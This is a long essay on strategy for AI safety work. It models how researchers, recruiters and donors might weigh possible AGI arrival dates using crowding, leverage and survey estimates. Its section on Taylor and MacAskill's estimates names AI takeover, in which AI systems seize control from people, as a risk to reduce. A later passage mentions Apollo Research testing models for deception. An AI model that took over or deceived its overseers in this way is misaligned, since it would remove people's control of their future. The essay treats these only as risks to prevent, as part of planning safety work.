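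Donors who save money for research by AI systems have a reason to spend some of it sooner, because benchmarks and methods for checking the results take years to develop. Without them, a donor in 2030 might be able to afford a lot of research but be unable to tell which findings to trust.

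## Which arrival dates give the most influence

A timeline gives the probability of each arrival date. To choose which dates to prepare for, people also need to estimate their leverage, which is how much good their work would do if AGI arrived on a given date. Leverage is V(t) in the expected-value sum, so a date half as likely as another deserves equal attention if their work would do twice as much good. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely in 2040 than in 2029 can still have good reason to prepare mainly for 2029 if they would have enough extra leverage then.

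A project's influence depends only partly on whether it is finished before AGI arrives. A one-year research project begun now will be finished in time in both cases, but it may matter a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other.

### Crowding

If AGI takes until 2040, thousands of other people will have worked on safety by then, so one extra project will make less difference. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) worked out how much less.

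He started from how little anybody knows about the difficulty of the problem. Suppose making AI safe takes somewhere between one research-year and a million, and each factor of ten is equally likely. Then the chance that x research-years are enough is log₁₀(x)/6. Going from 1,000 research-years to 10,000 raises the chance of success by one sixth. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by another sixth but takes ten times as much work. The value of one more research-year is the slope of this curve:

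$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{\log_{10} x}{6}\right) = \frac{1}{6 \ln 10} \times \frac{1}{x}$$

So the value is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work that people will have done when AGI arrives. The value falls as x grows, and this effect is called crowding.

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in five years, when the field will have done 10,000 research-years, and an 80% chance of arriving in twenty, when the field will have done 100,000. One more research-year now is worth 0.2/10,000 in the early case and 0.8/100,000 in the late one. The early case is a quarter as likely, but it accounts for 71% of the extra year's value.

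Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI arriving "soon", within twenty years of 2015, and "later", in the fifty years after that. He compared the value v of extra work on the soon case (S) with extra work on the later case (L):

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work the problem will have received. n reflects the nearsightedness that Ord described. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford supplied the estimates.

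| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by arrival, later to soon | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

By the median estimates, work on the soon case was 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later case (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though the researchers thought the later case was over four times as likely.

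That calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming the opposite, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until AGI arrives. If somebody raises the total by 1% today, it will still be 1% higher in 2030 or 2060, and on a logarithmic curve a 1% increase is worth the same at any size. The value of extra work then depends on how much work people have already done on each case, not on the arrival date. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the soon case.

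He expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that neither case was orders of magnitude more valuable to work on, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. He thought work on the later case was useful mainly for attracting more people, and that people doing it should plan accordingly. He tentatively thought people should put more effort into the soon case, partly because too few would volunteer for it. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably look foolish afterwards. But he warned that if a large effort seemed to promise AI soon and none came, people might stop listening to warnings about later AI.

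The ratios depend heavily on the estimates used. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the table gives a ratio of 0.12 for direct work, and multiplying the highest gives 153, though probably no single researcher held either set. The results also depend on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt said. Under that assumption, a tenfold larger total cuts the value of extra work by a factor of ten. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research spending, it cuts the value by a factor of five, and the ratio of 3.3 falls to about 1.7.

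The probabilities have changed most since then. The soon period ends in 2035, and Ord's forecast from March gives AI roughly as much chance of arriving by then as in the following fifty years. If the other medians still held, a probability ratio of 1 would raise the result to 15 for direct work and to 3 for work that attracts more work. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, and the amount of past work has certainly changed, but the case for early dates can now be made even after accounting for how research attracts people.

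### Reasons to favour early or late dates

Crowding is one of many considerations. In November 2020, when his timelines were getting shorter, Kokotajlo asked for other considerations in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (kokotajlod, 2020). He leaned towards thinking he would have more influence if AI came early, partly because he thought he could tell who would build it. If transformative AI came within seven years, he gave OpenAI a 40% chance of building it, DeepMind 20% and everyone else 40%. People worried about AI already worked at both companies. If AI took longer, a government or a less sympathetic company might build it, quite possibly in Asia, where he knew hardly anybody.

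One reader doubted that anyone could identify the leading companies even for an early date, since a social-media or trading company might be further ahead than it disclosed. The doubt was partly justified, because Anthropic, whose progress now drives some of the shortest forecasts, was founded only in 2021. But its founders came from OpenAI, so Kokotajlo's point about personal connections held up better than his list of companies.

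Another reader objected that Kokotajlo should have considered his own influence rather than his country's. His influence over AI might still grow if America's declined, just as one person's income can rise while GDP falls. Kokotajlo replied that his ideas had to pass through a chain of people to reach anyone important, and that these chains were shorter in the United States. His former boss shared a house with a top OpenAI researcher. Such connections do give a person influence, but few people have them, so they give a student in Jakarta or Warsaw no reason to share Kokotajlo's preference for early dates.

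The level of risk someone expects from AI can favour planning for either early or late dates. In *What timelines to act on*, a 2026 list of such considerations, Delaney points out that someone who expects AI to go well will probably think most of the remaining danger lies in unusually early dates, and can prevent the most harm by planning for those. Someone who expects disaster may think that humanity survives only if AGI comes late, and should then work on making the most of that chance. Kokotajlo made a similar argument about warning shots, which are small AI disasters that alert people before a large one. He said that if the chance of success is 1% without warning shots and 10% with them, he would probably achieve more by planning for a world that gets them.

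These arguments are consistent if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve like the one in Cook and Corlouer's model. If that chance is p, a little extra preparation raises it in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Suppose one person gives humanity a 50% chance if AGI comes in 2028 and 90% if it comes in 2040. The same preparation would then achieve 2.8 times as much in the 2028 case (0.25 compared with 0.09). If another person gives 2% for 2028 and 30% for 2040, it would achieve almost eleven times as much in the 2040 case. The two could have good reason to make opposite plans even if they agreed about when AGI will arrive.

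People also disagree about whether AI that arrives late will arrive more abruptly. Kokotajlo thought it would, because more hardware would be waiting to be used and the advance would be more likely to come from a new idea. He expected an abrupt arrival to bring fewer warning shots. Forethought expects the reverse, because if AGI takes until 2045, each improvement was probably hard to find, and further improvements should then be slow too. Slower progress leaves more time to react, so Forethought thinks late AGI is usually safer. If Kokotajlo is right, late AGI loses much of that advantage.

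Many people in AI safety are junior, as Delaney notes, and will have more influence in ten years than in two, which gives them a reason to favour late dates. One person who replied to Kokotajlo expected to have very little influence if AI came within four years, and therefore gave more weight to later dates, up to about the end of their life. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposes an exercise for choosing which date to plan for. A newcomer writes down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, makes a plan for each year as if certain of it, and estimates how much each plan would reduce the danger. They then multiply each estimate by the probability of that year and follow the plan with the highest product.

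The exercise depends on newcomers' guesses about their own usefulness, and several readers thought newcomers underestimate how useful they would be if AGI came early. Some people with a background in machine learning had made useful contributions in their first year. One reader had often heard aspiring researchers say they chose a PhD because they would have no impact if AGI came soon, and thought they were overlooking governance and outreach. If that reader is right, part of the case for late dates comes from people who considered only research.

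Delaney gives other reasons for favouring late dates. Some international agreements may take many steps, and the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation. But a war or another disaster could remove people's ability to influence AI before a late arrival, and this risk works like a discount rate.

Delaney finds the case for early dates somewhat stronger and suggests focusing on about the 30th percentile of one's timeline. That is around 2033 on Ord's distribution and early 2029 on the one Kokotajlo held in March. He presents this as a simplification, since in theory one should weigh every date. He also thinks different people should specialise in different dates, and would have staff at AI companies concentrate on very early ones and high-school students on later ones, even if they share the same forecast.

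### Can long-term work wait?

Delaney also argues that switching from plans for an early date to plans for a late one is easier than the reverse. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, there will still be time to start slower work, but it will be too late to do urgent work that was missed in 2027. He makes an exception for community building and other work that can't be rushed at the end. Forethought agrees that some long-term work loses value if it is delayed.

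An example shows how much the exception matters. Suppose somebody will spend one year doing research and one year recruiting first-year students, and must choose which to do now and which to do in three years. AGI will arrive in either three years or twenty. If it arrives in three, doing research first yields one research-year and recruiting first yields nothing. If it arrives in twenty, the research gets done either way. With L = 8 and k = 0.3, recruiting now then yields 3.6 research-years and recruiting in three years yields 2.7, so waiting loses 0.9 research-years. But if the number of recruits grows by 20% a year, the yields are 15.0 and 7.6, and waiting loses more than seven.

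Now suppose crowding makes a year of research ten times as valuable in the early case. If the recruits' numbers don't grow, research should come first as long as the early case has more than an 8% chance. If they do grow, that threshold rises to 43%. Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, so somebody who shares his forecast should do research first if the recruits' numbers don't grow and recruit first if they do.

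The reply that lost growth can't be recovered is therefore strong only if growth continues until AGI arrives. Effective altruism's growth slowed within a decade, and once growth levels off, a three-year head start adds little. Research can also attract people, so choosing it first doesn't stop all growth. Forethought points out that work aimed at early dates builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes late. One reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* thought such work usually stays useful on long timelines, and that work aimed at late dates tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

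### If AI research is automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045

A January 2026 Forethought note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compares leverage across three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development. That milestone would probably come before AGI changes the rest of the world.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it, and software improvements will probably make it much more capable very quickly. Most governments and industries will be using AI little more than they do now, and no binding international agreement will cover it. The AI safety community will be rich, because many of its supporters own shares in AI companies, but it won't have time to spend most of the money well.

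If it happens by the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, although China might, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken the companies that lead now. People will have had nearly a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's, and progress after full automation will probably be slower than in the 2027 case. By 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community will have had almost twenty more years to learn and save, but it may struggle to find good uses for its money if the field is crowded or the important decisions are being made in China.

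Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways to help. One is to lower the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by preventing somebody from using AI to stage a coup. Let p be the chance of avoiding takeover and V the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale where takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. The expected value of the future is p × V, so the benefits are

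$$\text{from reducing takeover risk: } \Delta p \times V \qquad \text{from improving the future: } p \times \Delta V$$

where Δp and ΔV are the changes that somebody's work makes. Arguments for early dates usually concern only Δp. But preventing a takeover is worth less if the people who stay in control are likely to waste the future anyway, so V also matters.

To estimate V, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the value lies in getting close to the best future, and that this requires avoiding four failures. The first is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than twenty people control almost all the world's resources. The second is another catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, that causes extinction or lasting damage. The third is that too few people with influence have values that would become good after enough reflection. The fourth is that people fix their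 values too early, or fail to strike bargains that let different values flourish together. Each probability in the table assumes that the failures above it don't happen, and multiplying the four gives V. Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
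| Enough influence for good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future (V) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

MacAskill's estimates are much lower, mainly because he thinks few people may have values good enough to lead to a near-best future, but both rate 2035 highest. If AI research is automated in 2027, they worry most about a small group in the United States seizing power before anybody can react. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead over other countries in that case, and a 22% chance that such a lead ends in a coup. For 2045, she puts the risk of a coup at 7%, but she gives China a 50% chance of gaining the lead and thinks power would become extremely concentrated about half the time if it did.

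Preventing takeover is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case on Taylor's numbers, and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. If someone could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, they would have to reduce it by more than 1.29 or 1.54 points in the 2027 case for the earlier date to have higher leverage. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, the required reductions would double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

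For 2045 to have higher leverage than 2035, the reduction would have to be 58% to 93% larger. The 93% should probably be about 75%, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. The risk of concentrated power only partly explains her low value for 2045. Even if that risk were zero, V would be only 0.21, because she also expects worse values and more failures of reflection, partly for reasons connected with China.

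### Direct workers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would achieve the extra 29% to 54% in the 2027 case, so they advise these people to focus on the earlier dates. Cotton-Barratt's formula supports this. If total safety research keeps growing at 21% a year, as technical staff numbers have, it will be about 4.6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. On a logarithmic curve, an extra research-year would reduce risk 4.6 times as much in the 2027 case. Even with the exponent of 0.3, it would reduce risk about 2.9 times as much, well above both thresholds.

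This holds only for work that people can use by the end of 2027. By November 2026 little more than a year remained, enough for an experienced researcher but not for most students. It also assumes that the chance of success in the 2027 case isn't very low. If someone puts humanity's chance at 2% in that case and 30% in the 2035 case, the S-shaped curve implies that the same preparation would raise it more than ten times as much in the 2035 case, which outweighs a 4.6-fold crowding advantage for 2027.

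Taylor and MacAskill think funders would have more influence if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. With a 2027 date, experienced people are scarcer than money, and Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could spend tens of billions of dollars well in time. With nine years to work, funders could start organisations and expand them gradually, and might eventually pay for a lot of work by AI systems that people can still control.

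That argument is about very large sums, though. Someone with $100,000 to give needs to find only one researcher or small project that can start next month. For that donor, the 2027 case may well have higher leverage, for the same reasons as for a direct worker. A foundation with $10 billion could also spend heavily on the early case until it ran out of opportunities there, and keep the rest for later.

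Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people who want to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over focus on later dates, around 2045. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI research is automated in 2027 and 80% if it takes until 2045. A project that adds 0.01 to V would then be worth 0.006 in 2027 and 0.008 in 2045, a third more. They expect a higher chance later because the world will have spent more on safety and learned more, and because slower progress lets people use weaker AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones. But they note that a later kind of AI might be harder to train safely, since today's models acquire a good grasp of human values by learning from human writing.

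They don't know whether improving V will be easier or harder later. People will understand the problems better and have more resources, but the safety community will probably have less influence over whoever is building AI. If improving V later is more than a quarter harder in the example, the 2027 case has higher leverage after all. Another reader of Ord's essay said that researchers working on problems other than alignment rarely ask how anyone would solve them if AGI came soon, and the best answer this reader had found was to pause AI development. Someone whose work helps only if AGI arrives late is relying on others to make sure that an early arrival doesn't go badly.

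Taylor and MacAskill call the estimates a rough calculation and many of the numbers guesses. MacAskill was particularly unsure about failures of reflection. Before the exercise, both thought the future would probably be most valuable if AGI came late, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. Afterwards, they thought a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 highest. If 2027 is given the same figures as 2035 in the rows for values and reflection, its V rises to about 0.26 for Taylor and 0.064 for MacAskill, and nearly all of the difference between the dates disappears. So the 29% and 54% depend mostly on the two rows with the least evidence. Taylor and MacAskill consider the general point, that V varies with the date, more important than the numbers.

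### How much leverage can change a decision

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applied leverage to the choice of whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. Instead of asking when AI will reach some level of ability, he asked when people will make the most important decisions about it. These decisions come both before and after the arrival of powerful AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had endorsed rough shares for each period, and tlevin multiplied them by guesses about leverage.

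| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In his example, the degree makes the student 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and has no effect after that. Without the multipliers, the student gives up 15 points by being away before 2029 and gains 40% of 45 points, or 18, so the degree is worth it. With the multipliers, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so starting work immediately is better.

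The multipliers crudely reuse the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. But a multiplier well below 3 would still count against the degree, which stops being worthwhile once the period before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of the following eight years. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be worth the delay.

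A degree at least leaves the student better prepared if nothing decisive happens before 2029. Research specifically for AI in the 2040s is riskier, according to tlevin, because crowding lowers its value and the researcher has to guess what the AI and the people controlling it will be like.

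## The options compared in one calculation

Suppose AGI arrives in 1, 9 or 19 years, each with a probability of one third. These intervals, counted from the end of 2026, give the three dates at which Forethought imagined AI research becoming fully automated. The equal probabilities are not Forethought's and are only illustrative, like the other inputs below.

An experienced person who does a year of direct research adds one research-year. If a research-year costs $200,000, a donor who gives $100,000 adds half a research-year immediately. A year of outreach adds k = 0.3 researchers after a delay of L years, where L is 1 for targeted outreach and 8 for rationality outreach. Using the same k for both favors rationality outreach, since many of the people it reaches will never work on AI safety.

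### Counting research-years

With the simplest outreach formula, k × (T − L), each option yields this many research-years:

| Option | AGI in 1 year | AGI in 9 years | AGI in 19 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Targeted outreach | 0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Rationality outreach | 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Targeted outreach comes out well ahead because one recruit can do many years of research. Someone who starts a year from now does 0, 8 or 18 years of research depending on the timeline, for an average of 8.7. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes much the same argument that Wage made in 2012 for recruiting an equally talented friend.

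Rationality outreach also beats direct research on average, but it does worse at two of the three dates. More than 90% of its total comes from the case where AGI takes 19 years.

### Adding crowding

These totals leave out crowding. If total safety research grows by 20% a year, then under the logarithmic curve used earlier, the value of one more research-year falls in proportion to exp(−0.2T), where T is the number of years until AGI. That factor is 0.82 if AGI arrives in one year, 0.17 if it takes nine and 0.02 if it takes nineteen.

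Multiplying every payoff by these values and averaging gives 0.34 for direct research, 0.17 for the gift, 0.17 for targeted outreach and 0.04 for rationality outreach. Direct research is now worth about twice as much as targeted outreach.

If AGI takes 19 years, targeted outreach still yields 5.4 times as much as direct research. But by then so many other people will have worked on the problem that 5.4 extra research-years barely matter. This crowding has the same effect on the comparison as changing the probabilities from one third each to about 81%, 16% and 2%. Outreach does badly because it achieves nothing in the one-year case, where extra work matters most.

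Cotton-Barratt warned against taking the expected value of a ratio instead of comparing expected values. In the example, targeted outreach yields 0, 2.4 and 5.4 times as much as research at the three dates. These ratios average 2.6 with or without crowding, so somebody who looked only at the average would choose outreach even where it does half as much good as research.

Direct research is worth more than targeted outreach only if crowding is fairly strong. The two are worth the same when the value of extra work falls by about 12% for each year that AGI takes. Applying Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research spending to the field's total research would make that value fall at a rate of 14%. Direct research would then be worth 0.41 and targeted outreach 0.35, but small errors in the other inputs could easily close that gap.

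### When recruits recruit

The calculation so far assumes that recruits only do research. If they also recruit others, so that their numbers grow at 20% a year, outreach is worth k × (exp(0.2(T − L)) − 1)/0.2 before crowding. After crowding, targeted outreach again leads, at about 0.72, and rationality outreach is worth about 0.11.

| Option | Research-years | After crowding | After crowding, if recruits also recruit |
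|---|---|---|---|
| Direct research | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gift | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Targeted outreach | 2.6 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Rationality outreach | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Targeted outreach recovers because the group of recruits now grows as fast as the field, so it keeps its share of the work. After adjusting for crowding, the value of outreach is 0.98 if AGI takes nine years and 1.19 if it takes nineteen. A year of direct research done now adds one research-year to a total that is larger the longer AGI takes, so its value falls from 0.17 on the nine-year timeline to 0.02 on the nineteen-year one.

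Rationality outreach recovers much less. Its recruits start seven years later, when the field is about four times as large, and growing at the same rate as everyone else never makes up for the late start. To match direct research, it would have to find far more people, with k at 0.93, about three times the assumed value.

The growth rate is the weakest part of this calculation. If the recruits' group grows at only 10% a year, targeted outreach is worth 0.32, slightly less than direct research. The two are equal at about 11%, which is between the growth rates reported earlier for effective altruism after its slowdown (roughly 10%) and for technical AI safety (21%). So the order of the two leading options depends on a rate that nobody has measured for recruits alone.

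*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* discounts research by 20% a year according to when it is done, regardless of when AGI arrives. If this discount replaces crowding in the first table, direct research stays at 1, targeted outreach falls to 0.65 and rationality outreach falls to 0.08. The three options rank in the same order as in the crowding calculation without growth.

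If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, as more advanced AI became available to study, targeted outreach would be worth 19 and rationality outreach almost 16. Research probably wouldn't gain value that fast for 19 years in a row, but these figures show how much the case for slow outreach improves if today's research is mostly premature.

### How likely an early arrival has to be

Let p be the probability that AGI arrives in one year, with the remaining probability split equally between nine and nineteen years. Ignoring crowding, targeted outreach is worth (1 − p) × 3.9, where 3.9 is the average of its values in the nine- and nineteen-year cases, 2.4 and 5.4. Direct research is worth 1, so it is worth more than outreach when 1 − p is below 1/3.9, or p is above about 74%.

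After accounting for crowding and for recruits who go on to recruit others, direct research is worth 0.819p + 0.094(1 − p) and targeted outreach is worth 1.087(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 55%. The table gives the value of p above which direct research beats each kind of outreach.

| Calculation | Targeted outreach | Rationality outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Research-years only | 74% | 44% |
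| Crowding | 17% | Research leads at any probability |
| Crowding, and recruits also recruit | 55% | 8% |

Lifland and colleagues put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%. Across most of that range, targeted outreach does best if there is no crowding or if recruits go on to recruit others, though in the second case direct research does best at the upper end. If there is crowding and recruits don't recruit others, direct research does best across the whole range. Ord's forecast gives about a 10% chance of arrival within three years, and on it targeted outreach does best in all three calculations, although they use only three arrival dates and so can only approximate his forecast.

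The assumptions matter less for rationality outreach. Even when the calculation ignores crowding, outreach is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in 2027 is 44% or lower. Anyone who takes crowding seriously must be nearly certain that AGI won't arrive that year. This helps explain why Christiano could reasonably prefer outreach in 2011, when he was sceptical of AGI within twenty years, and why few people with 2026 forecasts should prefer it now.

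Using a single early date is crude, because outreach with a one-year delay achieves nothing if AGI arrives in exactly one year but something if it arrives a little later. Moving the early date from one year to two makes the crowding result much closer, at 0.29 for direct research and 0.24 for targeted outreach.

### What if k is wrong?

With equal probabilities, targeted outreach matches direct research at k = 0.12 if the calculation ignores crowding, at 0.58 if it includes crowding, and at 0.14 if it also includes recruits who recruit others. An organiser who adds one researcher every three years therefore does better than direct research in two of the three calculations, and one who adds a researcher every ten years does worse in all three.

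The published evidence is not enough to distinguish between these organisers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports an audit of 17 programmes, including MATS and BlueDot Impact. None published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants, and only one published its full cost per outcome. The auditor, an evaluation specialist new to the field, used AI to find the figures, then checked each one on the programmes' own pages.

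Surveys of people in the field suggest that k is above zero but can't show how large it is. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023 who were working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks. When asked for their four most important influences, 60% named a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient's capacity-building team, and 25% named a university group. By the post's own account, the sample came partly from organisations doing this work, and people may have thought of Coefficient-funded programmes because Coefficient was asking.

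k may also be falling. *AI safety undervalues founders* says that applications for MATS fellowships are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the amount of research talent actually deployed grows only 1.25-fold. If the gap continues, an applicant's chance of ending up in research falls by about 30% a year. An organiser who mainly produces more applicants would see k fall from 0.3 to 0.14 in two years, which is about the break-even value when recruits also recruit. The essay's author founds and builds such organisations and is arguing for more founders, but the same numbers suggest that starting a place for researchers to work may now add more people than finding another hundred applicants.

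### Varying the delay

If the calculation ignores crowding, raising L from one year to three lowers the value of targeted outreach only from 2.6 to 2.2, and outreach still matches research at L = 9. If it includes crowding and recruits who recruit others, the same change lowers the value from 0.72 to 0.45, and outreach stops leading when L reaches about 4.2 years. The delay matters more in the second case because each lost year also removes the growth that would have followed from it.

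*The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes careers that show how widely L can vary. Marius Hobbhahn was given *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015 and began safety research in 2022. Neel Nanda went to a rationality camp at 17 or 18 and took his first AI safety internships three or four years later, after his undergraduate degree. Max Nadeau went to a workshop as a student, got an offer to help teach a machine-learning bootcamp and had three weeks to learn the material. The bootcamp led to an internship.

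The post's author chose these people because they now do work she considers important, so their cases don't show how many others dropped out. But they suggest that eight years may be too long an estimate for some rationality outreach. At L = 4, and if recruits bring in others, rationality outreach would be worth 0.36 after crowding, slightly more than direct research. However, a camp that moves its students into AI safety within four years works much like targeted outreach.

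### The size and use of the gift

The assumed gift of $100,000 is worth half as much as direct research in every version, because both pay off immediately. To match a year of targeted outreach at $200,000 per research-year, a gift has to buy 2.6 research-years (about $520,000) with no crowding, 0.51 (about $103,000) with crowding, and 2.2 (about $430,000) if recruits also recruit. The $100,000 gift is almost exactly as good as outreach in the crowding case and far behind in the others. For someone who can't do research and is choosing between giving $100,000 and recruiting for a year, giving is the better choice if the chance of AGI in one year is above 87% with no crowding, 34% with crowding, or 72% if recruits also recruit.

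A donor could also pay for outreach. A commenter on *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* assumed that it costs $30,000 to bring in a new researcher, who then does ten years of research after adjusting for quality and delay. That comes to 333 research-years per million dollars, compared with five when a donor pays researchers $200,000 a year. At those costs, a $100,000 gift would bring in 3.3 researchers, who in the example would do 29 research-years between them on average. Even after crowding, and without any further recruiting, their work would be worth 1.9, about eleven times as much as the same gift spent on research.

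The comparison is too favourable to outreach if recruits can't get funding for their salaries. Eight years of research at $200,000 a year costs $1.6 million, so the $30,000 is a small part of the total cost. The commenter's figure is therefore plausible only where talent is scarcer than money.

### A newcomer with two years of training ahead

A newcomer who spends this year recruiting gives up the last year of research before AGI, or nothing if AGI arrives during training. In the example, that loss averages 0.67 if the calculation ignores crowding and 0.06 if it includes crowding.

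Targeted outreach scores higher than this in all three calculations, at 2.6, 0.17 and 0.72. Changing the probability of an early arrival doesn't change the order, because neither option achieves anything if AGI arrives in one year. In the crowding case, therefore, an experienced person should do research and a newcomer should recruit, even if they share the same forecast. If the newcomer has $100,000 to give, donating it is about as good as recruiting on average, and is the newcomer's only option that helps if AGI arrives in 2027.

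Even in the crowding case, k only has to reach 0.11 for newcomers to do better by recruiting first. A stronger objection to recruiting first is that starting training earlier can lead to a better position. One person who set up an AI safety club at college later regretted much of the time they spent on it, and judged that their direct work had significantly more impact. The calculation leaves out this benefit of training earlier, because it counts the lost year as a year of average research.

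Training can raise a person's yearly impact as well as qualify them to start. tlevin first tested his two-year master's degree against a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033. Skipping the degree gives seven years of work, and taking it gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also equivalent to seven. With the three dates used here and a boost that lasts until AGI, taking the degree scores 11.2 and skipping it 9.7 if there is no crowding, but with crowding the scores are 0.72 and 0.91. tlevin found the same reversal when he gave more weight to early decisions, although his boost ended in 2036.

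### Harm, attraction and unequal quality

All of these calculations assume that outreach does no harm. But some recruits may end up making AI more capable. If each of them undoes as much as a safety researcher achieves, then with crowding and recruits who recruit, targeted outreach falls behind direct research once they make up more than about 27% of recruits. This seems unlikely for a programme like MATS, since an analysis of its alumni found only 1.4% working on AI capabilities, compared with 78% on alignment. Bad outreach could also do damage that no value of k includes, such as convincing officials that people worried about AI are cranks. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* accepts that such work can do harm but expects well-informed, thoughtful people to do much more good.

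The example also assumes that research never attracts new researchers, though safety research may now draw in more people than Christiano expected in *Timescales Matter*. If each year of research brings in 0.16 new researchers a year later (about one for every six years of research), and they recruit like everyone else, direct research matches targeted outreach even with crowding and growth. A well-known paper or a good supervisor could plausibly attract more, but most routine projects probably don't.

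Finally, the example assumes that an experienced researcher and a new recruit are equally productive. When recruits go on to recruit others, the experienced person should stay in research if they are more than about 2.2 times as productive as the average recruit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* assumed a much larger difference, comparing a scientist of ten times average ability with students of 0.9 to 1.5 times average ability. It noted that researchers' abilities may differ by several orders of magnitude, but that it is hard to predict who will be exceptional.

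That uncertainty can favour outreach too. Hobbhahn later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and said it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". If one recruit in fifty founds an organisation that gives the field the equivalent of twenty researchers, the average recruit is worth about 1.4 researchers, and the estimate for targeted outreach rises from 0.72 to 1.0. This assumes that the twenty would not have worked on AI safety elsewhere.

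## Dividing effort and the value of better forecasts

The comparison so far applies to one person choosing while everyone else carries on as before. If a thousand people agreed with its inputs and all moved to targeted outreach, the field would soon have far more organisers than supervisors, and too few researchers for the recruits to join, even though each person had calculated correctly.

Someone deciding for all of them would divide them up. Take a community of 100 people, where some do work that helps only if AGI arrives within five years and the rest do work that helps only if it arrives later. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, putting x people on early work is worth

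$$p \ln x + (1-p)\ln(100-x)$$

where p is the chance of arrival within five years. One more person adds about p/x to the early work or (1 − p)/(100 − x) to the late work. The best division makes these equal, which happens at x = 100p. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so on his forecast 20 people should prepare for that and 80 for later dates. If all 100 prepared for the likelier case, nobody would be doing the early work, where the first few people would achieve the most.

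### Hedging and betting

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends hedging, meaning putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. If success in the early case is worth twice as much, the best number in the example rises from 20 to 33. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge more. But he worries that people already working on AI safety are betting on an early date instead of hedging, since he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones.

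Delaney isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the community is doing. He also suggests that somebody work out how much effort currently goes towards each date. Pleas to focus on a particular date are a poor measure of the effort going towards it. In 2026, research fellowships were due to train more than 2,000 people, most of whose work would come after 2027, which suggests that the community had not committed all its effort to that year.

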